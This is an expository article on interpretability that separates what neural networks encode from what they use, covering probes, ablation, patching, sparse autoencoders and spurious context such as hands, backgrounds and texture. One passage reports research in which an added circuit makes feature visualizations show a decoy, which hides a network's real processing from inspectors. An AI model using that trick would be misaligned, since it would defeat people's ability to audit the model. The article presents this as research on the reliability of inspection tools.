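# How to tell which concepts a model uses from the context it only encodes

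## What it means for a model to use a concept, and how that is tested

An image classifier is a neural network that learns from labelled photos how to sort new ones. Suppose a company trains one to recognise phones, using photos in which every phone is held in a hand and no hands appear without a phone. The trained classifier labels all of these photos correctly, but it could be responding to the phone, the hand or a mix of the two. If it relies on the hand, it might miss a phone lying on a table in a customer's photo.

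The hand is *co-occurring context* because it usually appears with the phone in the training data but is not part of it. A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general. Real networks learn such correlations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. A Google network generated pictures of dumbbells that included arms.

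As a network processes a photo, it computes lists of numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer, and the last layer turns them into a score. A network *encodes* a concept if an observer can read the concept's value, such as whether a hand is present, from the activations. It *uses* a concept if changing that concept alone, in the input or inside the network, changes the output.

A network can encode a quantity without using it to compute its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *i* + *j* + *k*, and a third holds *k*. The output weights on these units are 0, 1 and 0. Anyone can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit's value would not change the output.

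### Reading a concept

The standard tool for detecting encoding is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a network's activations. Researchers run labelled photos through the network, record one layer's activations, train the probe to predict "hand" or "no hand" from them, and test it on held-out photos. Most probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The weights define a *direction*, a combination of activations that may represent the concept.

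High accuracy on the held-back photos shows that the information is present but little else, for reasons that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the concept, or later layers may never use the information. A sufficiently flexible probe can also fit noise. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real labels. Checking for the other problems requires different data or an intervention, so both reviews treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses.

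### Changing the photo or the network

*Counterfactual data* are pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept, such as a photo of a phone in a hand and the same photo with the hand edited out. If the network's score changes, the network uses the hand. But removing a hand also uncovers part of the phone and may leave traces of retouching, and the network may respond to those. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) used a generative model to produce such pairs. They warned that the generator can also reproduce correlations between concepts, adding cars when the experimenter asks only for bicycles.

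*Ablation* removes part of the activations to see how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation sets the chosen numbers to zero, mean ablation sets them to their average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets them to the values they took on another input. The choice can alter the result. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that zero has no special meaning for a network, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) notes that zero ablation can cause disruptions that never occur naturally. An average can also be a value that never occurs naturally. For example, a unit that only takes the values 0 and 1 could be set to ½. Resampled values do occur naturally, but they also carry other information from the input they came from. Researchers can also ablate a single direction by subtracting the part of the activations that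 lies along it. If ablating a concept changes nothing, the network may still use that concept, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

*Activation patching* copies activations from a model's run on one input into its run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. They then run it on the Colosseum sentence, overwrite one layer's activations with the saved ones, and check whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for each layer shows where the landmark matters. Both sentences are in English and are completed by a location, so the patch tests only the difference between the landmarks. Replacing the Louvre sentence with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead locate where the model stores the language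 of the prompt.

In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations, or subtract it, and observe how the behaviour changes. A common way to find a direction is to take a chatbot's average activations on requests it refuses and subtract its average activations on requests it answers. If adding this direction makes the chatbot refuse harmless requests, the direction influences refusal. Barez and colleagues caution that steering may disturb several features at once or work through pathways that the network does not normally rely on. An intervention can therefore mislead too, as a later case about gender and verb number shows.

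All of these methods except ablation and patching need a researcher who has already named the concept. A *sparse autoencoder* starts from the activations alone. It is a second network that rewrites the activations *a* as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. In the standard version, training minimises

‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *â* is the reconstruction, *z* lists the strengths of the features, and λ sets the price of activity. People or language models then inspect the inputs on which each feature is strongest and give it a label. The label describes when the feature is active. Finding out what the feature does takes a further intervention.

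Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a probe for truthfulness in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the probe's direction into features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped the output up to 27% of the time. Ablating equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it 6% of the time, and ablating random sets flipped it 1% of the time. The probe's weights alone did not show which of its features also mattered to the model.

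The gap between encoding and use also differs from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested four models on relations between a category and its members. In two Llama models, researchers could read the relation and control word predictions through it fairly well. In Qwen3 14B, they could often read the relation just as well but could control predictions through it only weakly. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports a starker gap in a model that reconstructs the paths of neutrinos. Researchers could reliably read some physical concepts from the model's features, but removing those concepts did not change the predicted direction of the particle.

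### Putting a number on use

To say how much a concept matters, researchers average the difference it makes. For a change to the input, Goyal and colleagues define the effect of a concept *C* on a classifier *f* as

E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*x*) | do(*C* = 0)]

where E is the average over inputs *x*. The notation "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means that the experimenter sets the concept and leaves the rest alone, which is not the same as picking out photos in which the concept happens to be present.

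They tested the definition on pictures of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. With enough training data, the network still learned to ignore colour. Recolouring a bar did not change its prediction, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, an older measure that relies on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

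For a change to the activations, Barez and colleagues use the corresponding average

E[*M*(*f*(*x*)) − *M*(*f*(*x*; *S* ← *s̃*))]

*S* is the part of the network under test, *s̃* is the replacement value (zero, an average or a value from another input), and *M* is a number that summarises the output, such as the score for "phone". A positive result means the original activations raised *M*.

Both averages depend on the inputs they are averaged over. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal as their example. If changing a model's activations alters how often it refuses, the experiment supports a claim about those changes on the prompts tested. It does not establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the result will hold for new attempts to get round refusal.

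An experimenter also chooses whether to remove part of a network or insert it. A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it breaks the behaviour, and *sufficient* if inserting it into a run that lacks the behaviour produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither property implies the other. If an output needs two components together, removing either one breaks it, but inserting only one doesn't produce it. If either component is enough alone, inserting one produces the output, but removing one does no visible harm. Some language models have arrangements of this second kind, with backup components that compensate when an ablation disables the usual one. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the loss, so the ablation showed less than a third of what the component normally contributes.

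### Three phone classifiers

We can work all of this out exactly for the phone photos. Let *p* be 1 if a photo shows a phone and 0 if not, and let *h* be 1 if it shows a hand and 0 if not. In training, *p* and *h* are always equal. Three classifiers each compute a score that should be 1 if there is a phone and −1 if there isn't.

| Photo | *p* | *h* | A: 2*p* − 1 | B: 2*h* − 1 | C: *p* + *h* − 1 |
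|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone in a hand (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither (training) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Phone on a table | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Empty hand | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly, and a million more photos of the same two kinds would not distinguish them, but deleting the hand from a phone photo does. The deletion changes the score by 0 for A, −2 for B and −1 for C, which shows that A does not use the hand, B uses only the hand, and C gives the hand and the phone equal weight. By Goyal and colleagues' formula, the average effect of the hand is therefore 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Simply comparing the training photos with hands to those without would give a difference of 2 for all three models, including A.

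However, one edit can fail to distinguish classifiers that use a concept differently. Suppose classifier D scores 2*ph − 1, which is 1 if the photo shows both a phone and a hand and −1 otherwise, and classifier E scores 1 if the photo shows either and −1 otherwise. Both also fit the training data. Deleting the hand from a phone photo lowers D's score by 2, as it does B's, and leaves E's at 1, as it does A's. Adding a hand to an empty photo distinguishes D from B and E from A. B and E rise to 1, while D and A stay at −1. The hand is therefore necessary but not sufficient for D to score 1, and sufficient but not necessary for E.

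The average hides this. If half the photos contain a phone, the hand has an average effect of 1 on each of C, D and E. So it helps to look also at the effect on single inputs, which *CEBaB* (2022), a study of concept effects in language models, defines separately from the average.

### Two traps

Suppose that classifier A stores only *p*, so its only information about hands comes from whether there is a phone. A researcher trains a probe for "hand" on its activations, using the training photos. The probe scores 100%, because in those photos a hand appears exactly when *p* is 1. It also scores 100% on held-back photos of the same kind. The check with random labels does not reveal the problem, because the probe has found a real pattern and will score far higher on the true labels. Only photos of a phone without a hand, or a hand without a phone, show that the probe is detecting phones. It predicts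 a hand for every phone on a table and misses every empty hand, so on an even mix of the four kinds of photo it is right half the time.

Ablation can also mislead when one unit encodes two concepts. Suppose that C computes its score from one bundled unit, *u* = (*p* + *h*)/2, so that the score is 2*u* − 1. On a photo of a phone in a hand, *u* is 1. Zero ablation changes the score from 1 to −1, and so does replacing *u* with its value from a training photo with neither object. If half the training photos show phones, mean ablation sets *u* to ½ and the score to 0. All three ablations show that the bundle matters, but not which half of it does, because changing *u* changes both halves together. Ablating the single unit *p* in A, or the single unit *h* in B, would give the same numbers. Whether a researcher reported that the classifier relies on hands or that it relies on phones, as it should,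 would therefore depend on how they had labelled the unit.

Bundles like *u* occur in practice. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a sparse autoencoder with too few features merges correlated concepts. In their simplest experiment, they trained an autoencoder with one feature on two artificial concepts, one of which appeared only when the other did. The learned feature combined both, with the dependent concept at about a quarter of the main one's strength. They then tested autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 features on the language model Gemma-2-2b. Those with more features blended concepts less, but none avoided it entirely.

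In the artificial experiments, an autoencoder with enough features separated two concepts that were correlated but sometimes differed. The phone photos are harder because *p* and *h* never differ there, and one feature for the pair rebuilds the activations more efficiently than two would. Joshi and colleagues describe the same limit for a related method that learns from pairs of texts, which cannot recover sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in the data. Photos of a phone without a hand, or a hand without a phone, would supply the evidence missing for the phone classifier.

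## Dumbbells with arms: objects and their usual company in image classifiers

In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) produced pictures of dumbbells with arms by generating images that a classifier would score highly as "dumbbell". They suggested that the training photos might have included no dumbbell without an arm holding it.

Researchers call this technique *feature visualization*. Training keeps the photos fixed and adjusts the network, whereas feature visualization keeps the network fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise *x*, works out how the score *s* for "dumbbell" would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score:

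*x* ← *x* + η ∇*s*(*x*)

Here ∇*s*(*x*) lists the effect of each pixel on the score, and η sets the size of the step. After many steps, the image scores very highly. Replacing *s* with the activation of a unit inside the network gives a picture of what strongly activates that unit.

Without further constraints, the result looks like noise to a person. The Google team therefore required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photos. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes other constraints, such as penalising very fine patterns, jittering the image between steps, or using a second model that has learned what realistic images look like. Stronger constraints make the pictures more realistic, but also make it harder to tell whether a detail came from the network or the constraint.

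### What the highest-scoring picture leaves open

Olah and colleagues argued that feature visualization separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them. The argument has some merit because random noise contains no arms. If arms appear in the visualization and the constraint did not supply them, then arm-like pixels raise the score.

But this does not show whether the arms affect the classifier's decision. Suppose a classifier computes the score 10*d* + *a*, where *d* is 1 if the image shows a dumbbell and *a* is 1 if it shows an arm, and labels the image "dumbbell" if the score is above 5. The highest-scoring image contains both, but adding or removing an arm never changes the label. If the score were *d* + 10*a*, the highest-scoring image would still contain both, but the label would depend only on the arm.

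A single generated picture can also mislead about what a unit responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture looked like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different pictures for the same unit, the common element was fur. One of the photos that activated the unit showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone can alter a network so that its visualizations are unrelated to how it processes photos. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, a Google image classifier. A detector in the circuit distinguishes photos from the artificial images that arise during visualization, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the original unit's signal when the input is a photo, and the signal of a decoy unit of the researchers' choosing when it is artificial. They proved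 mathematically that the altered unit then has the decoy's visualization, and they made the Mona Lisa appear as the visualization of one such unit. The network's accuracy on photos fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody had tampered with the dumbbell network, but Geirhos and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in unaltered networks. In the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the activations for a visualization of a class were no more similar to those for photos of that class than to those for photos of other classes. The researchers also proved a limit on what can be predicted from a unit's highest and lowest activations and the inputs that produce them. For neural networks in general, no way of predicting the unit's activation on another input from this information alone can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint, which is off by at most half the range.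 A visualization is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about context, but testing them requires photos.

### Adding noise to the fingers

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2022) ran such a test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of photos with about 1,300 training photos each. They called a feature *core* if it is always part of the object and *spurious* if it is context that co-occurs with the object. The method has four steps.

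Singla and Feizi started with a ResNet-50, a common type of image classifier, trained to resist small changes to photos meant to mislead it. People find the units of networks trained this way easier to interpret. The penultimate layer has 2,048 units, and each class score is a weighted sum of their activations plus a constant. For each class, they multiplied each unit's average activation by its weight in the class score and kept the five units with the largest products.

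Second, they showed crowd workers the five photos that activated each unit most, with heatmaps marking the regions responsible. Five workers judged whether the unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, the unit counted as spurious. Across 232 classes, workers judged 160 of 1,160 class-unit pairs to be spurious, and these came from 93 classes.

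Third, for each unit, they selected the 65 photos that activated it most from the class's training set, and used the heatmaps as masks. Other workers checked whether the heatmaps still marked the same thing in these larger sets, and agreed that they did for 95% of the spurious units.

Finally, they added noise to the marked regions and gave the photos to a standard ResNet-50. The altered photo is

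*x* + σ(*z* ⊙ *m*)

where *z* is random noise, *m* is a mask with values from 0 to 1, ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength. At the strength they used, 0.25, the contents remain recognisable to a person.

Noise on fingers lowered accuracy for "band aid" by 41.54 percentage points, or 27 fewer correct classifications across the 65 photos. Noise on the surrounding keys lowered it by 46.15 points for "space bar", and noise on food lowered it by 32.31 points for "plate".

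Noise anywhere in a photo might confuse the network, so these drops need to be compared with the drops from noise on core regions. For "drake", a male duck, the network classified 95.4% of the clean photos correctly. Noise on either of two spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of three core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core region.

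These are the striking cases, but averaged over classes, noise on spurious regions did about as much damage as noise on core regions in all four standard models that Singla and Feizi tested. They concluded that the models do not distinguish between an object and what usually appears with it. The choice of photos also favours large effects, since each set contains the photos in which the unit responded most strongly.

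### Feeders without hummingbirds

The noise experiment tests only whether the fingers are necessary. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) tested whether context is enough on its own by collecting real photos that contained the context but not the object.

Researchers began with the hummingbird photos in ImageNet. About 15% of them clearly show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. To find such subgroups, the researchers looked for the directions in the penultimate layer along which photos of the same class varied most. One person then inspected ten directions for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours in total, and a second person checked the results. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

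Neuhaus and colleagues then searched 9 million other photos for the same features. Four classifiers labelled photos of feeders "hummingbird" with no hummingbird in them. They did so even for photos of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Graffiti was enough for the label "freight car", and eucalyptus leaves were enough for "koala". Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal these errors, because the test photos of hummingbirds contain hummingbirds.

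The researchers published Spurious ImageNet, a collection of 75 photos for each of 100 of the features. They included a photo only if at least two of the four classifiers had mislabelled it, so the collection shows that a feeder can be enough to cause a wrong label, but not how often this happens.

Models can still be compared by the chance that a random photo of a real hummingbird gets a higher "hummingbird" score than a random photo from the feeder set. This chance would be 1 for a classifier that always ranked the real birds higher, and ½ for one that could not tell the two sets apart. Averaged over the 100 features, the large classifier ConvNeXt-L reached 0.803 when trained only on the standard 1,000 classes, and 0.910 when first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. The larger version has separate classes for bird feeders and eucalyptus, which may be why training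 on it helps.

The team also intervened inside the robust ResNet-50 they had used to find the features, removing any positive contribution of a spurious direction to its class score. The measure rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. So the directions that people had labelled by looking at pictures did contribute to the errors.

### How widespread the reliance is

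*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the labelling from *Salient ImageNet* to all 1,000 classes. With five units per class, this gave 5,000 links between a class and a feature. People judged 630 of these links, across 357 classes, to be spurious.

They put the spurious units on a common scale and, rather than adding noise, ranked the photos of each class by how strongly those units responded. Otters in water ranked near the top, for example, and otters on land near the bottom. They then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation photos. All 89 models did worse when the context was missing, by 10 to 30 percentage points.

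The gaps varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and the same classes tended to have large gaps in different models (average correlation 0.69). Moayeri and colleagues inferred that the training data matter more than the network's design. They also shrank the gaps by retraining only the last layer on low-ranked photos.

In 15.7% of the classes, the models did worse when the context was present. For "car wheel", accuracy was 54.2 points lower on the photos with the most car in them, probably because the body of a car is also evidence for the various car classes. Context can therefore strongly influence a decision while lowering the score of the right class relative to other classes.

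The ranking has the advantage of using only real photos, but it compares different photos rather than intervening. An otter on land may also be further away or in an unusual pose, and such differences could account for some of the gap.

For 15 classes, including "ski", "hockey puck" and "balance beam", all five units were spurious. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had workers outline the objects in photos of these classes. They then tried greying out the object, greying out a box around it, and covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the photo. With each method, the classifier DeiT still chose the original label from all 1,000 classes more than half the time, several times the rate for a comparison set of more typical objects. When they added equal amounts of noise to the object and to the background, the background noise often did more harm. The objects in these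 classes also tend to be small and off-centre, and the standard cropping of test photos sometimes removes them entirely.

### Unnatural photos

Grey boxes and patches of noise raise the same problem as traces of retouching, because the classifier may be reacting to how strange the photo looks and not to the missing concept. Singla and Feizi used noise instead of black patches for this reason. Neuhaus and colleagues object to both noise and masks because noise requires accurate outlines, a mask that follows the object preserves its shape, and a box large enough to hide the shape may cover much of the scene.

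*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that suggest how large the problem can be. The researchers tested language models that accept images, asking, for example, whether a photo contained a fire hydrant. For each object, GPT-4 proposed things that often appear with it, and an object detector ranked real photos by how clearly these things were present. The paper reports the cue with the largest effect for each object, so the results describe strong cues rather than average ones.

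OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini recognised objects in everyday scenes 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. In photos that did not contain the object, the cue raised false reports from 1.4% to 11.2%. A bird feeder led another model, LLaVA, to report a bird. Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, showed the same pattern, with false reports rising from 0.3% to 6.8%. *DASH* (2025) searches a collection of billions of web images for such false reports.

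Hosseini and colleagues also removed objects by deleting the pieces of the image that contained them before the model processed it. For an older model, Qwen2-VL, the rate of false reports in strong contexts was 35.3%, compared with 13.5% in real photos without the object. In weak contexts, it was 15.1%, compared with 1.8%. The researchers attribute the increase to the unnatural inputs, but part of it may arise because a scene that originally had a hydrant is more likely to look like a place for hydrants than one that never did. Either way, comparing strong and weak contexts is more informative than treating the 35.3% as the effect of context in ordinary use, because the researchers altered both sets of photos in the same way.

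In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) made a similar comparison with better control over the scene. They cut a rectangle containing the object out of each photo and used an image-editing model to fill the hole. They then shrank the rectangle to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or the top right corner of either its own background or a random one. The full image was 224 pixels wide. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that scored 76.13% on the original photos.

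| Width of object | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 65.87% | 64.16% | 46.58% | 46.57% |
| 84 pixels | 56.46% | 52.47% | 28.44% | 27.37% |
| 56 pixels | 38.62% | 32.53% | 8.71% | 7.03% |

Shrinking and pasting lowered accuracy by about 10 points even when the object was large, central and on its own background, so comparing the composites with the original photos would overstate the role of context. Comparing one composite with another avoids most of this problem. Switching to a random background lowered accuracy for centred objects by 19 points at the largest size and 30 points at the smallest. Position had a much smaller effect, at most about 6 points. Some artefact of the pasting probably remains, because the edges of the pasted rectangle stand out more against a foreign background.

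The same network's reliance on context thus varied greatly with the size of the object. This fits the finding that the objects in *Hard ImageNet* are unusually small. It also means that a single figure for how much a classifier uses the background applies only to photos like those in the test.

### Texture or shape: two tests, two verdicts

An object's texture is part of the object, but researchers have used similar experiments to test whether classifiers rely on it too much. In 2019 a team led by Robert Geirhos used an algorithm to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. The team reported that people usually named the object that matched the shape, while convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, usually named the one that matched the texture.

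*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three flaws in that experiment. The "texture" also included colour and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, so it took up more space than the shape. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The researchers instead took ordinary photos from 16 classes and weakened one cue at a time. Cutting a photo into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts the object's overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also disrupts the shape of its parts. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges weakens texture, and converting the photo to greyscale removes colour. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the models and 20 human participants kept.

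| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that the older networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

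Both conclusions can be right, because the experiments measure different things. Suppose a classifier gives each class 3 points if the texture matches and 2 points if the shape matches. When the cues conflict, the class that matches the texture always wins, 3 to 2. When the texture is removed from an ordinary photo, the right class still wins, 2 to 0. The conflict experiment would show that the classifier always prefers texture, while the suppression experiment would show that it doesn't need texture. As with the backup components in language models, a cue can contribute to the result even if removing it doesn't change the result.

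Burgert and colleagues partly addressed this by suppressing two cues at once. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained, lower when only texture remained, and close to zero when only colour remained, which supports their conclusion about shape. However, they did not suppress texture and shape equally. By their measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling on the finer grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates block edges that ordinary photos do not have. The gap between 79.5% and 27.6% therefore probably exaggerates the difference between the cues.

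This objection applies less to their comparison across fields, because they applied the same treatments to the same architecture. ResNet-50s trained on medical images depended more on colour than those trained on everyday photos, and ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. Like the spuriosity rankings, this suggests that the training data is a main influence on what a network uses.

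Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise both experiments. The usual score for a conflict experiment is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either cue. A model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. They named neither in most images, so the apparent preference for texture rested on a minority of the answers. Kim and colleagues also argue that Burgert and colleagues' method does not fully account for fine texture.

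Kim and colleagues built a replacement with separate images for shape and texture, and reported accuracy on each instead of a ratio. Convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. These figures do not establish a preference for texture, because the texture images show things like strawberries and brain coral, which may be easier to recognise than the clocks, hourglasses and similar objects in the shape images.

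## Birds and their backgrounds: both encoded, one chosen by the last layer

The image tests in the previous section depended on whatever context photographers had captured. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) controlled the context by cutting birds out of photos and pasting them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). A classifier trained on the resulting data set, Waterbirds, has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background, so the four combinations of bird type and background differ greatly in size.

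| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 184 | 3,498 |

In the test images, half the birds of each type are on water and half are on land.

### Worst-group accuracy

A classifier that looked only at the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

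A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way learned to classify every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group, waterbirds on land, was 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by about half a percentage point.

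A low worst-group score does not by itself prove that a classifier relies on the background, partly because some of the labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) mentions three landbird species labelled as waterbirds. If a classifier correctly calls one of these birds a landbird when it is on land, the benchmark counts an error that looks just like reliance on the background.

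### Birds on grey

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested the background's role more directly by putting the test birds on plain grey. They trained ResNet-50s on versions of the data that varied the share of birds with a matching background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
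|---|---|---|
| 50% matching | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds failed on most images in its worst group, yet it recognised birds on a grey background about as well as the network trained on balanced data. So it could use the bird, but a conflicting background often outweighed it.

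The network in the last row trained only on grey, so it could not have learned the link between birds and backgrounds from Waterbirds, but its score also fell to 75.2% when backgrounds appeared. Unfamiliar clutter or associations from its earlier training on ImageNet could explain the drop. Comparing the first three rows gives better evidence of learned reliance, because those networks all trained on birds with backgrounds and differed mainly in how often the two matched.

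Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task and trained networks to name the background. When bird and background matched in 95% of training images, removing the bird from the test images raised worst-group accuracy from 77.4% to 93.1%. The networks therefore had no fixed preference for backgrounds.

They also found that the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. To see why this matters, suppose a simplified network computes 2*b* + 3*g*, where *b* is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and *g* is 1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for grey. It answers "waterbird" if the result is positive. A waterbird scores 2 on a grey background but −1 on land, so the network gets the land image wrong. Changing the formula to 3*b* + *g* corrects this error without changing how the network computes *b* or *g*.

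### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tried the equivalent on the real network. They trained a ResNet-50 on the skewed data as usual, froze everything except the last layer, and threw that layer away. They then fitted a new last layer on held-out images, using equal numbers from each of the four groups. If *a* is the list of activations that reaches the last layer, and *y* is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, fitting means choosing weights *w* and a constant *c* that minimise

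Σ log(1 + exp(−*y*(*w*·*a* + *c*))) + λ‖*w*‖₁

The sum penalises wrong and low-confidence answers. The last term penalises the size of the weights, which pushes the weights on unneeded activations towards zero. The researchers repeated the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected, because the background is a helpful cue when it matches the bird 95% of the time. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photos in which blond men are rare, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy for hair colour from 46.9% to 88.3%.

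The new layer is a linear probe for bird type, trained on balanced data, and its accuracy shows that the frozen network encodes bird type. Unlike most probes, it has no layers after it, so its output is the network's answer. Much of the original network's error therefore came from how its last layer weighted the information rather than from a lack of information about the bird.

The held-out images need to be balanced. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found no improvement when the images were as skewed as the training set. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that fresh images help because the network has not already fitted them.

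### Where the bird features came from

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used the same procedure to compare ways of training the rest of the network. One of these, group DRO, trains the whole network to do well on the group where it performs worst. It reached 90.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 68.8% for standard training. After the researchers refitted both last layers, group DRO scored 90% and standard training 91.1%. Group DRO's original advantage apparently came from better last-layer weights, not better features for recognising birds.

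The result is weaker evidence about training on Waterbirds than it seems, because these experiments, like most work on this data set, began with a network already trained on ImageNet. When Izmailov and colleagues skipped the training on Waterbirds and fitted only a last layer, the network reached 88.2%. Most of its ability to recognise the birds was therefore there before it saw any misleading backgrounds, and the researchers advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of what networks learn under spurious correlations.

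Kirichenko and colleagues' own results without ImageNet pretraining also support this. A network trained on Waterbirds from scratch had a worst-group accuracy of 6.9%, and refitting raised it only to 53.9%, but Waterbirds is a small dataset. On CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images, refitting a network trained from scratch gave 85.0%, so that network had learned to encode hair colour despite its correlation with gender.

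How well a network encodes a concept alongside a correlated one depends on the strength of the correlation and the difficulty of the concept. In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture of a car or a truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network ignored the vehicle. Its features could be used to tell cars from trucks with roughly 61% accuracy, about the same as those of a network trained on the digits alone (guessing gives 50%). When 1% of the training images broke this match, the network encoded the vehicle well enough for a refitted last layer to identify it nearly as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

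### Spanish code and English prose

Waterbirds has 240 training images that break the link between bird and background. An experiment on language models left out such exceptions. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, to answer X for Spanish passages containing code and Y for English prose. Sorting by language or by the presence of code would have fitted the training data perfectly. When they then gave the model Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

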